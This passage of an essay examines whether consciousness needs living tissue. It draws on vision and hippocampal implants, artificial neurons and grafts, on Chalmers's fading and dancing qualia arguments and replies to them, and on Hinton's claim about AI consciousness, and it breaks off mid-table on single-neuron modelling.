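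The other study, published in 2026, involved a 27-year-old man who had lost his sight through a brain injury. As UCSB's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* explains, researchers trained a neural network to predict his cortex's response from the stimulation pattern and the cortex's activity just beforehand. They then searched for patterns that would produce a chosen response. The activity they recorded after stimulation predicted the shape, size, brightness and colour of his phosphenes better than the stimulation settings did. Both sides would expect this if the experience depends on the living cortex's response, which the implant only triggers.

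An implant can easily get credit for work that living tissue is doing. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who had been blind for over three years because of damage to both optic nerves. Two days after surgeons implanted an electrode array, he began to see people moving near him. He later read large letters with the array switched off, and some of this sight remained 18 months after surgeons removed the array. His optic nerves must have kept some working fibres. Nobody knows whether stimulation, surgery or something else made them useful again, but the electrodes were not replacing lost neurons when he read the letters.

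### A model of part of the hippocampus

The hippocampal prosthesis comes closer to replacing neurons because it calculates what a group of them would have done. Within the hippocampus, an area called CA3 sends signals to another called CA1. Electrodes record from CA3, a processor predicts how CA1 should respond, and other electrodes stimulate CA1 in that pattern. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* contrasts this with ordinary deep brain stimulation, which typically repeats a fixed pattern.

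The model adds memory and noise to the threshold rule of McCulloch and Pitts. For each CA1 neuron it calculates

w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε(t)

and predicts an impulse at time t if w(t) reaches a threshold θ. The term u is the combined effect of recent impulses from CA3, weighted by how long ago each arrived. It also allows for pairs of impulses, because two close together may have more or less than twice the effect of one. The term a is the after-effect of the CA1 neuron's own recent impulses, and ε is random noise. Researchers fit the weights to recordings from the animal or patient. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that the model accurately predicted CA1's impulses in eight people with epilepsy.

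In the first test of the device, Theodore Berger and colleagues trained rats to remember which of two levers they had just pressed and to press the other after a delay. *Memory Prosthesis* reports that rats with chemically damaged connections between CA3 and CA1 succeeded less than half the time without the device and over 90% of the time with it. This is the clearest case so far of a machine taking over a connection inside the brain. However, *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* reports that patterns recorded from one rat also improved the memory of another, so some of the benefit may come from a general boost to memory formation rather than from restoring an animal's own signals.

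The gains in people have been smaller. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested eight patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. The patients saw a picture and later had to pick it out from several. With stimulation based on the model, they did about 37% better than without it after a short delay, and 35% better after a longer one. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024), Roeder, She and colleagues tried fixed stimulation patterns meant to represent kinds of picture, such as animals or buildings. Performance changed significantly in 22% of the combinations of patient and kind of picture, with about two improvements for each decline. Patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain did better, with changes in 38% of combinations and more than four improvements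 for each decline.

In these patients the device added signals to a living hippocampus. The 2022 study *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* argues that a true prosthesis must replace the output of the hippocampus. But even a complete replacement would be a weak test of whether consciousness needs living tissue. The patient known as H.M. lost much of the hippocampus on both sides to surgery in 1953. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he was awake, talked normally and plainly had experiences.

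| Device | What it bypasses or assists | Living neurons that still do the work | What the person experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | Bypasses hair cells | Spiral ganglion, brainstem, thalamus and cortex | Speech, often distorted at first and clearer with use |
| Visual cortex implant | Bypasses the eye, optic nerve and thalamus | Visual cortex and the areas it connects to | Spots of light and some simple shapes |
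| Hippocampal prosthesis | Bypasses the link from CA3 to CA1 in rats, assists it in people | CA1 and the rest of the brain | Researchers measured choices of pictures, not what remembering was like |

### Artificial neurons in hardware

Engineers can build a circuit that behaves like a neuron, instead of calculating the neuron's output in a processor. In 2019 Kamal Abu-Hassan and colleagues made silicon circuits in which separate components reproduce the behaviour of the channels that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane. They adjusted these components to match recordings from single rat neurons, some from the hippocampus and some that control breathing. When they injected the same currents into a circuit and the corresponding neuron, the two voltages rose and fell in almost the same way.

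Later devices have matched other properties of neurons, including their low voltage. A neuron's impulse is a change of about a tenth of a volt, while many artificial neurons need several times that. In 2025 Shuai Fu and colleagues used protein filaments from bacteria to build one that works at about a tenth of a volt. When they connected it to living heart cells, it responded to changes in how the cells beat. In 2023 Padinhare Cholakkal Harikesh and colleagues sent signals the other way, from an artificial neuron made of a conducting polymer to the vagus nerve of mice, which changed the animals' heart rate by about 4.5%.

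All these results concern one artificial neuron or a few. Much larger systems use far simpler units. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, has up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons, nearly as many as a typical large stroke destroys. Its neurons are digital and follow simplified rules, and nobody has matched them one by one to the cells of a brain. Even the most faithful single circuits match only a neuron's response to injected current, whereas a neuron in the cortex receives input through thousands of synapses whose strengths change with experience.

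### Grafts of living tissue

After a stroke, a graft might replace lost neurons with new living ones. The FRONT programme at ARPA-H, an American research agency, aims to repair the cortex this way. In 2020 Sara Palma-Tortosa and colleagues transplanted neurons grown from human stem cells into rats that had had strokes. Six months later the rats had recovered the use of their forepaws, but they used them less well when the researchers silenced the transplanted cells with light. In 2023 Dennis Jgamadze and colleagues put small pieces of lab-grown human brain tissue into the damaged visual cortex of adult rats. Within three months some of the new neurons responded to visual stimuli, and a few responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle. Human stroke trials have mostly used injections of stem cells, whose benefits may come largely from chemicals that the cells release.

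A graft replaces lost neurons with new living cells, whereas a chip replaces them with a different material. If a graft gave a person back the ability to see movement, that would show that the experience did not depend on the original cells. Both sides already accept this, since proteins and other molecules in a healthy neuron are continually replaced. It would be more useful to compare grafts with chips. If living grafts restored an experience and chips with the same connections and firing did not, the difference in material would be an obvious possible explanation.

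### Replacing a piece of cortex

No device has replaced a circuit shown to be sufficient for experience. The implants send signals into living tissue, and the tissue's response seems to determine what the person experiences. Their success therefore shows that artificial signals can shape experience, but it does not show that experience can occur in artificial parts.

A more informative experiment would replace a cortical area whose loss removes one kind of experience. The area for seeing movement would be a good choice, because Zihl's patient lost that ability but could still recognise objects and colours. Researchers would record the signals entering and leaving the area while it worked normally, then build a device that produced the same outputs from the same inputs, with the same timing. They would temporarily silence the living area, perhaps by cooling it, and switch the device on and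 off without telling the patient when it was on. With the area silenced and the device off, the patient should stop seeing movement.

This is far beyond present engineering. Even one square centimetre of cortex has about 8 million neurons, while *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes a visual implant in monkeys with 1,024 electrodes. If engineers could build the device, switching it on might have any of these results.

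| Result with the device on | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The patient detects movement and reports seeing it | The device supplies what the rest of the brain needs to detect and report movement. The experience might still occur only in the living tissue around it. |
| The patient detects movement but denies seeing it | The device restores a skill without the usual report, as in blindsight. It may have failed to copy something that the experience needs. |
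| The patient neither detects nor reports movement | The device has failed to do the area's work, so the result says little about its material. |

Researchers would have to test patients' performance as well as ask for reports, because people with Anton's syndrome sincerely claim to see when they cannot. But even if a patient passed every test, the main dispute would remain open, because both sides expect the same reports if the device's outputs exactly match those of the living brain area it replaced.

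Klatzmann and Doerig think this problem already arises for Fernández's patient. They say that anyone who thinks biology matters regardless of how it processes information must always doubt her reports of seeing light, because the implant is not biological. That seems too strong. Her visual cortex was alive and responding, so someone who thinks experience needs living neurons has no special reason to doubt her. The problem would become serious only if a device took over the cortex's work.

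Researchers would learn more from a complaint than from a report that nothing had changed. Suppose the patient said that movement looked wrong, although the device's electrical outputs matched those of the living area as closely as anyone could measure. Something else the area normally does, such as releasing a chemical, would then probably be affecting the neurons that produce the report, and the engineers would have copied the organisation in too little detail. They could add the missing effect and repeat the test. The complaint would start to count in favour of living tissue only if every non-living substitute for that effect failed.

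## A brain whose neurons are replaced by chips one at a time

An engineer who had replaced one area of a patient's cortex with a device could continue area by area until no living neurons remained. If the devices copied the tissue exactly, the patient would say throughout that nothing had changed, whether or not consciousness needs living tissue. The patient's report therefore could not settle the question. Chalmers tries to avoid this problem by asking what the patient would have been experiencing halfway through if the all-chip brain experienced nothing.

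### Earlier versions

In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn replied to John Searle, who had just argued that running a program is not enough to make a machine understand anything. Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing a speaker's brain cells one at a time, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He suggested that, on Searle's view, the speaker would keep talking exactly as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it. Steven Savitt discussed a similar case in 1982, in another comment on Searle's argument. In 1985 Tom Cuda used one to attack what he called neural chauvinism, the assumption that only neurons can give rise to a mind.

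In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described three possible outcomes. The chips might preserve both the person's experience and their behaviour. They might preserve the behaviour while experience gradually disappeared. Or they might leave the person conscious but paralysed. Chalmers sets paralysis aside, because chips that paralyse someone have not copied the brain's organisation. He argues against the outcome in which behaviour continues and experience disappears.

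### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, a shouting crowd and a throbbing headache. He also imagines Robot, which has the same functional organisation as he does but is made of silicon chips. For the sake of argument, he supposes that Robot experiences nothing because silicon is the wrong material.

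He then links himself to Robot by a long series of small changes. First, one chip replaces one neuron. Its sensors turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones. The chip calculates what the neuron would have done, then converts the result back into electrical and chemical outputs. Next, a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips share an ordinary digital connection, so they need no converters between them. As the block of silicon grows, only the chips at its edge need converters. By the end no living brain cells are left, but the system still controls the same body and reacts to the same game.

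Chalmers thinks that if Robot were not conscious, experience would have to disappear during the replacements in one of two ways. It could stay vivid and then vanish at a single replacement, or it could fade over many. He finds both so implausible that he concludes that Robot is conscious.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| The person at the start has vivid experiences. | Empirical. Nobody in this dispute denies it. |
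| Chips could replace the neurons one at a time without changing the organisation. | A claim about what the laws of nature allow, not about what engineers can do. |
| If the all-chip brain experiences nothing, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. | Meant as a matter of logic. |
| Experience would not vanish suddenly. | Empirical. Chalmers generalises from known laws of nature. |
| If experience faded, someone in the middle would be conscious, rational and badly wrong about their own experience. | Philosophical. It assumes that the brain's organisation determines what a person judges. |
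| Conscious, rational people are not that badly wrong about their own experience. | Empirical. Chalmers generalises from familiar cases. |

### Could experience vanish at a single step?

Chalmers gives two main reasons for ruling out a sudden end to consciousness during the replacement. Any particular point, such as half the neurons or a quarter, would be arbitrary. A sudden end would also require a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know, because in known fundamental laws a smooth change in one quantity produces a smooth change in another. If consciousness did end at one crucial neuron, one could repeat the experiment inside that neuron and find that exchanging a few molecules ended a person's entire experience of a basketball game.

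Sudden changes do happen in nature. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, gives the example of a vase hanging from a rope that someone cuts one fibre at a time until the vase falls and smashes. Chalmers had anticipated this kind of example. He says small causes can have large effects, but the effect still passes through intermediate values, as the vase passes through every height on its way down. If consciousness disappeared in the same way, it would fade.

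In 2024 Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez gave the objection a mathematical form. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes their example, in which the vividness of experience, H, changes according to

rate of change of H = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here L represents the number of active neurons, on a scale that extends below zero. H settles where its rate of change is zero. For someone who starts out vividly conscious, dividing by H and solving gives H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L)) ÷ 2. If L is below −0.25, the number under the square root is negative, so this solution doesn't exist and H falls to zero.

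| L | Vividness at which H settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 |
| −0.26 | 0 |

Nothing in the equation is abrupt, yet a tiny change in L takes the person from fairly vivid experience to none. Chalmers was therefore too quick to say that a sudden loss would need a break in the laws. But Mogensen points out that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this one. H also takes time to fall and passes through every value in between. As it fell, the person would still describe a vivid game. A mistake lasting a second would be easier to accept than one lasting years, so the example makes a sudden loss less absurd without removing the problem of fading.

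### A man who is wrong about what he feels

If experience fades, there must be someone about halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe sees a tepid pink where Chalmers would see bright red. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and his headache is a mild twinge. But he has the same functional organisation as Chalmers, so he admires the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. He sincerely judges that his experiences are vivid. He can even sort shades of red that look identical to him.

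Chalmers admits that this involves no contradiction. He objects that we know of no rational, conscious being so out of touch with its own experience when nothing is wrong with its thinking.

In Searle's version of the case, the patient knows what is happening to him, so he doesn't have Joe's false beliefs. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice, which he can no longer control, say that he sees a red object.

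Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in this patient's brain for his horror to occur. The surviving neurons are only some of those that supported the thought that this was a good game, and they still receive the same signals and respond in the same way. Searle cannot attribute the new thoughts to the chips, since he is supposing that chips have no thoughts. A patient with total locked-in syndrome also has thoughts that nobody can hear, but panic and calm would involve different activity in that patient's brain. In Searle's patient, a recording from every remaining neuron would look exactly like one from a man enjoying the basketball. The reply is convincing because, for Searle to be right, a new and true belief would have to appear without any change in how any cell behaves.

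Joe's mistake is harder to dismiss because something like it happens to real people. Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind but sincerely claim to see. Chalmers answers that these patients are not fully rational. They invent details and make excuses, and someone who can no longer form beliefs properly might believe anything. Joe, by contrast, reasons as well as Chalmers does.

Chalmers says that Joe's mind is working properly because it has the same organisation as Chalmers's own. Ned Block, as Mogensen reports, argues that Joe's introspection is failing completely, which would naturally count as a malfunction. Block objects that Chalmers's view makes organisation the only measure of healthy functioning, when the dispute is about whether anything else matters.

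Unlike Joe, who correctly describes what is in front of him, the patients get it wrong, so other people can tell that something is amiss. The clinical cases show that a conscious person can be massively mistaken about their own visual experience, but not that this can happen to someone who makes no other mistakes.

Healthy people may also be less reliable about their own experiences than Chalmers assumes. Some say they feel their shoes on their feet all day, and others say they feel them only when they think about it. Unless people's experiences differ enormously, one group is wrong about much of what it experiences, without any brain damage. But these mistakes are about experiences at the edge of attention, whereas Joe is wrong about a headache he is complaining of.

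### A series with no definite middle

Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one by one avoids the slippery-slope reasoning of the old puzzle about heaps of sand. In that puzzle, a million grains make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so by repetition a single grain is a heap. Chalmers would be making the same mistake if he argued that a conscious person stays conscious when any one neuron is replaced, and must therefore stay conscious when all of them are. Instead, he allows that experience might fade by degrees, as a heap shrinks, and gives a separate reason for thinking that nobody could be in Joe's position.

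But if grains are removed from a heap one at a time, there may be no definite answer partway through to whether it is still a heap. Mogensen argues that the same could be true of consciousness as chips replace neurons.

He starts from the view that an experience simply is a pattern of activity in a living brain, much as water is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but consisted of other molecules would not be water. On this view, the same pattern in silicon would not be the experience. Number the people in Chalmers's series X₁ to Xₙ, from the original person to Robot. Call the original person's experience of the game E, and call the pattern of brain activity that it consists of N. Mogensen then reasons as follows:

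1. The overall pattern of activity stays the same all the way along. Only the material that carries it changes.
2. "Brain activity" is a vague term. It clearly applies to X₁ and clearly does not apply to Xₙ, but there is no sharp boundary between them.
3. For someone in the middle, it is therefore indeterminate whether they have N, and so whether they have E.
4. No other pattern of brain activity replaces N, so nobody in the series definitely has a different, fainter experience.

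On this account, experience doesn't vanish at a single step, because there is no neighbouring pair in which the first definitely has E and the second definitely lacks it. It doesn't fade as Chalmers imagines either, because Joe never sees a tepid pink. Mogensen compares the series to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

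Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reasonable definition of a brain could set the minimum share of living neurons anywhere from 30% to 70%. As chips replace neurons, the person still has E under fewer and fewer of these definitions, but the experience need not grow dimmer.

| Living neurons | Share of definitions on which the person has E |
|---|---|
| 80% | 100% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% |
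| 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 0% |

In the middle row, the person has the full experience under half of the definitions and no experience under the other half. This does not mean the experience is half as vivid.

Joe then no longer breaks Chalmers's rule that conscious, rational people are usually right about their own experience, because the rule covers only conscious people and Joe is not definitely conscious. He may be wrong when he claims to be conscious, but Robot makes the same claim, and anyone who thinks Robot is unconscious already accepts that such a claim can be wrong.

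Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. If so, one replacement must end N, and E disappears with it. Mogensen uses an analogy to make this seem less strange. Imagine writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until the marks no longer form a sentence. Similarly, whatever carries an experience might degrade while the colours it presents stay vivid until the end. People usually examine an experience by attending to what it presents, so Joe would have no faded colour to notice.

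The order of replacement creates a problem for this reply. Suppose chips replace all the neurons that handle vision first. The person would seem to lose visual experience while still hearing the crowd and feeling the headache, and would have no idea that anything was missing. That would be another version of Joe. Mogensen avoids this by assuming what he calls neural holism, the view that parts of the brain's activity are conscious only because they belong to a larger pattern that is conscious as a whole. On this view, the neurons for hearing would not produce an experience of sound by themselves. As chips take over vision, it becomes indeterminate whether the person is having any of the experience, including the sound.

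This doesn't imply that a patient whose visual cortex has died loses all other experience. The patient's remaining neurons form a complete pattern that contains no visual information, whereas Joe's pattern still includes visual information, which chips now process.

Neural holism is controversial, but it follows naturally from combining a biological theory with the idea that experience as a whole comes before its parts. Chalmers accepts that idea, with some caveats. Philosophers who reject it often think that small areas of visual cortex can each produce experience. Mogensen points out that such local activity may not be available for a person to report. If these philosophers are right, people might often be wrong about their experiences, and Chalmers's rule would be in doubt even without neural holism.

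Mogensen shows that at least one kind of biological naturalist can escape the fading argument, but they must accept that when Joe says his head is throbbing, there may be no fact about whether he is in pain. Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, find a state between experience and no experience impossible to understand. Mogensen replies that a sharp boundary is also hard to believe in, because evolution led from microbes to humans by small steps. He also thinks that anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity should expect consciousness to be vague, because brain activity is vague.

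His reply works best if being biological is part of what an experience is. But living tissue might instead cause experience by producing a certain amount of something, such as a chemical or an electric field. Replacing half the tissue could then halve that amount, and we would again have to ask whether experience had faded or stopped.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has some experience. Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. People in the middle of the series might then see shades of purple, and none of them would have to be badly wrong about their experience, since they would still see a difference wherever they reported one. Chalmers uses a second argument to rule this out.

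Chalmers first needs two systems that are physically almost the same but have noticeably different experiences. He divides the series of replacements into ten equal stretches, ending at 10%, 20% and so on. If D is the difference between the experience at the start of the series and the one at the end, the changes across the ten stretches must add up to at least D, so at least one of them must be D/10 or larger. That change is noticeable if D is more than ten times the smallest difference a person could notice, as the difference between seeing red and seeing blue easily is.

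The systems at either end of that stretch differ in only a tenth of their parts. The limit matters because Chalmers next imagines swapping those parts inside one person's head. If he swapped half the brain at once, someone could say that he had created a new person, with no earlier experience to compare with the present one. With much smaller steps, every change might be too small to notice. He thinks that swapping 20% or 25% might also work. Even with a tenth, the argument can't rule out a very slight difference, such as one between two dark reds, because ten unnoticeable changes could add up to it.

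Suppose surgeons install the silicon version of that tenth in the first person as a backup, beside the living circuit. Both circuits receive the same inputs, which keeps them in corresponding states, but a switch determines which one sends output to the rest of the brain. The person looks at an apple and sees red. Flipping the switch makes him physically almost the same as the second system, so he should now have its experience, which we can suppose is blue. If the switch is flipped repeatedly, his experience of the apple alternates between red and blue. But the rest of his brain receives the same signals from either circuit, so he shows no surprise and does not think anything odd is happening.

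| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Silicon can copy the circuit's function exactly. | A claim about what the laws of nature allow. |
| If material alone can change red to blue, two systems within a tenth of each other have noticeably different experiences. | Arithmetic, given how far apart red and blue are. |
| A circuit with no influence on the rest of the brain makes no difference to experience. | An assumption about how experience depends on the brain. |
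| A person's organisation determines whether they judge that something has changed. | Philosophical, as in the fading argument. |
| A rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in their own experience. | Empirical. Chalmers generalises from ordinary life. |

The same set-up can be used against the idea that Robot has no experience. If Robot had none, experience would be noticeably more vivid at one end of some tenth of the series than at the other. Flipping the switch back and forth would then make the person's experience of the game brighten and dim without their noticing.

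Chalmers also argues that if experience could change while function stayed the same, this might be happening to us now. The molecules in our neurons are constantly replaced while the neurons keep doing the same jobs, so the colours we experience might be changing without our knowing. He thinks function is the only principled place to draw the line between replacements that could change experience and those that couldn't. But a biological naturalist can draw it at life, because a neuron stays alive as its molecules are replaced, whereas a chip that takes its place is not alive.

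People can miss large changes in what is in front of them. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, a stranger asked pedestrians for directions, and another person took his place while two men carried a door between him and the pedestrian. About half the pedestrians did not notice, though they could have if they had attended to the stranger's face. The person with the switch, by contrast, could stare at the apple, knowing exactly what to look for, and still report no change.

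### Would anyone be there to notice?

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, argue that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the person with the living circuit CarboBob and the same person with the silicon circuit SiliBob. CarboBob sees a red apple, then SiliBob sees a blue one. For the change to be noticeable, SiliBob must be able to compare his blue with CarboBob's red.

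van Heuveln and colleagues think that he can't. Remembering a colour, on their account, means partly recreating the experience with the same brain mechanisms that produced it. SiliBob has to use his silicon circuit to remember the apple, so he remembers it as blue. For him the apple has always been that colour. It is therefore no surprise that he reports no change.

This answers the charge that a person could stare at a dancing colour and miss it, since no system ever experiences the dancing. But if CarboBob and SiliBob are the same person, that person is still mistaken, because he now has a vivid and false memory of what the apple looked like a moment ago. If they are two people, changing a tenth of someone's brain can replace one person with another, even though every plan and memory seems to carry over. Van Heuveln and colleagues leave open how many people there are, because they think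 either answer would assume what is in dispute. Their objection also assumes that the replaced circuit is the one that recreates colours in memory. That is plausible if the circuit is the visual cortex, but less so if the living part of the brain keeps its own record of how red looked.

Aides raises the more practical doubt that brains may be partly random, so the two circuits could drift into different states. Switching between them might then produce a flicker that neither would produce alone, and the person could notice it. But switching between two living circuits that had drifted apart could cause the same flicker, so it would show that the circuits no longer matched without showing that silicon had changed the colour.

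In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing argument was the more powerful of the two, because the change is so immediate. Mogensen notes that Chalmers now prefers the fading argument.

### Asking the person with the chips

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed gradual replacement as a test. Surgeons would install chips one at a time, and after each one the person would check whether any part of their experience had gone. If it had, the process would stop. If the person reached a fully silicon brain without detecting a loss, we would have good reason to think that silicon can support consciousness.

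Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that Schneider's chip test would not convince the people who need it. Anyone who already trusts the finished silicon brain when it claims to be conscious doesn't need the test, and anyone who distrusts that claim has no good reason to trust it from a brain that is 99% silicon, or 60%. Introducing the chips slowly doesn't help, because people can become mistaken gradually.

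They illustrate this with a deliberately simple model of introspection. Suppose one part of the brain checks on experience by querying other areas, and a chip replaces an area involved in feeling thirsty. The chip does everything the living area did, including answering queries, so the introspecting part receives the usual reply and the person concludes that they still feel thirsty, whether or not the chip supports any feeling of thirst. The chip's designer need not intend to deceive anyone, because a chip that copies the area's function also copies its answers.

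Some philosophers hold that genuine introspection can't be wrong, because the experience is part of the judgement about it. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that a sceptic would then doubt whether the person was introspecting at all after the chips went in. The person could not resolve that doubt by checking again.

Chalmers says that if he underwent the switching experiment himself, he would report that red looked the same throughout and become even more convinced that organisation determines experience. He adds that this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But the view that consciousness needs living tissue predicts the same report equally well, so he would be wrong to become more confident. The test could still detect faulty engineering, and Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest using it to check whether chips have copied the brain's internal structure as well as its outward behaviour.

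The same problem weakens both of Chalmers's arguments, though neither relies on anyone's report as evidence. He appeals to the rule that rational people are usually right about their experience and notice when it changes. We know this rule from living brains, in which a large change in experience normally comes with a change in the signals passing between brain areas. In his thought experiments, the signals stay exactly the same by design. A failure to notice is then much less surprising than in ordinary life, just as we would expect a banknote scanner to accept a forgery that matches every feature it checks.

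If a biological naturalist says that experience causes the report in a living brain, but that something else causes the same words in a chip, then nobody could find out by introspection which had happened in their own case. Chalmers's arguments show that anyone who denies that a silicon brain would be conscious must accept either that people could be undetectably mistaken about their own experience or, with Mogensen, that some people would be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. The arguments don't prove that a silicon brain would be conscious.

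### Why stroke and dementia are not cases of fading

Doctors have not seen fading qualia, because no patient has lost neurons while keeping the functions they performed, as Joe does. Experience does diminish when people lose neurons, but those people lose the neurons' functions too.

| Person | What happens to function | What the person reports |
|---|---|---|
| Zihl's patient, who could not see movement | She has trouble pouring tea. | The liquid looks frozen. |
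| Someone with Anton's syndrome | They walk into furniture. | They can see. |
| Someone with Alzheimer's disease and anosognosia | They cannot manage their money. | There is no problem. |
| Joe | Everything works as before. | The game is bright and loud. |

In Chalmers's series, someone with 1.2 billion chips has lost as many neurons as a typical large stroke destroys, but they speak as well as before because the chips do what the neurons did.

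When experience fades in ordinary ways, function changes too. Chalmers mentions falling asleep. A drowsy person experiences less, but they also respond less and don't usually believe they are wide awake.

Cases of stroke and dementia cannot show that experience would fade as chips replaced neurons, or that Joe would notice if it did. The injury to Zihl's patient changed the signals reaching the rest of her brain, so she could say that the tea looked frozen, but Joe's chips keep those signals the same.

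### Hinton's shorter version

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks, brought the replacement argument to a wider audience in early 2025. Andrew Marr asked him in an interview on the British radio station LBC whether he thought consciousness had perhaps already arrived inside AI. Mindplex's *AI could be already conscious, says Geoffrey Hinton* (2025) reports that he answered "yes, I do". Hinton explained his answer by asking Marr to imagine replacing one of his brain cells with a tiny device that received and sent exactly the same signals. Marr agreed that he would still be conscious, and Hinton suggested that it was clear where the argument was going.

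The first of the argument's two steps leads from a living brain to one made entirely of exact substitutes. Hinton's brief version of this step is close to the heap paradox, since agreeing that consciousness survives the replacement of one cell does not commit anyone to agreeing that it survives the replacement of all 86 billion. He needs something like Chalmers's argument against the possibility of Joe to get from one cell to all of them.

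The thought experiment doesn't support the claim that existing AI systems are conscious. Engineers made today's language models by setting up layers of simple calculations and adjusting the numbers in them until the models predicted text well. The units in these layers don't correspond one by one to anybody's neurons, so the models are not functional isomorphs of a brain, and Chalmers's principle implies nothing about whether they are conscious. Someone could accept that an all-chip copy of Marr would be conscious and still think that no existing AI is.

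Hinton has another argument for the second step. He imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone puts a prism in front of the lens, so the chatbot points at an object in the wrong direction. When told about the prism, it says it had the experience of seeing the object somewhere else. Hinton thinks it would be using the word "experience" just as people do. Replacing neurons cannot show whether that is enough for the chatbot to feel anything, because that is a question about what the word means.

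In *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn't conscious*, Ball objects that we cannot separate what a brain does from what it is. If he is right, the replacement would fail at the first neuron, because nothing made of another material could do everything a neuron does. This would not refute Chalmers's principle, which concerns only what a silicon isomorph would experience if one could exist. But the principle would then give us no reason to expect consciousness in silicon.

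## What a living neuron does besides switching

Chalmers's series begins by replacing one neuron with a chip that affects its neighbours exactly as the neuron did. Whether such a chip is possible depends on how much a neuron does. The pyramidal neuron is the main excitatory cell of the cortex. Thousands of synapses cover its dendrites, the branching fibres that collect its inputs, and a long fibre called the axon carries its impulses away. McCulloch and Pitts reduced this cell to a sum and a threshold, which leaves out much of what it does.

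### What the threshold rule omits

The dendrites do some computing before signals reach the cell body. At many synapses, glutamate acts on a channel called the NMDA receptor, which lets much current through only if the membrane around it is already partly excited. Neighbouring synapses therefore strengthen one another's effects, and a group of them can set off a local impulse in one branch. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model human neuron could produce about 25 of these local impulses independently at the same time, compared with 14 in a model rat neuron.

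Some human dendrites also respond when either of two groups of inputs is active but not when both are. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", and no single threshold unit can produce it. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, the unit would have to meet four conditions:

- it stays off when neither input is active, so θ > 0;
- it turns on for the first input alone, so w₁ ≥ θ;
- it turns on for the second input alone, so w₂ ≥ θ;
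- it stays off when both are active, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ, which is more than θ because θ is positive, so the last condition fails. Three units can compute exclusive or: one for "or", one for "and", and one that fires when the "or" unit is on and the "and" unit is off.

A neuron's voltage also varies continuously, and an impulse can begin at any moment. Seth points out that in Turing's abstract machine only the order of the steps matters, not how long they take. In a neuron, two weak inputs may trigger an impulse if they arrive one millisecond apart but fail to if they arrive fifty apart. Shapira and colleagues report that human pyramidal neurons in the outer cortex can follow changes in input at up to about 400 to 600 cycles a second, compared with 100 to 200 in rats.

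Not every signal uses a synapse. Some neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and reaches nearby cells whether or not they are connected. Neurons also exchange signals with glia, the brain's other main class of cells. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues put human glial precursor cells into the brains of newborn mice, and the mice later learned several tasks faster than normal. The electric fields around neurons also affect them. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied weak fields to slices of rat cortex and changed the voltage inside a neuron by less than half a millivolt, which was enough to shift the timing of its impulses.

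Finally, the cell grows and keeps itself alive. It forms new synapses and loses old ones, replaces its proteins, and burns fuel to pump charged atoms across its membrane. Some signalling may be part of this upkeep. Seth cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who proposed in 2023 that neurons fire some impulses partly to stop harmful by-products of metabolism from building up.

### A network that imitates one neuron

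One partial measure of this complexity is how large a network of simple units must be to do what one neuron does. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) describes how Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured this in a study first published in 2021. They used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, including the shape of its dendrites and the behaviour of its channels. They fed the model random inputs for more than 200 hours of simulated time and recorded its output. They then trained artificial networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the modelled neuron would fire, given only the inputs it had just received.

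The networks had layers of units, and each unit added up weighted inputs from the layer before. The researchers scored each network by the chance that it would rate a millisecond in which the neuron fired higher than one in which it did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Neuron to imitate | Network that succeeded | Input history it used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
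| A simple neuron that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold | One hidden unit | 80 milliseconds | 0.997 |
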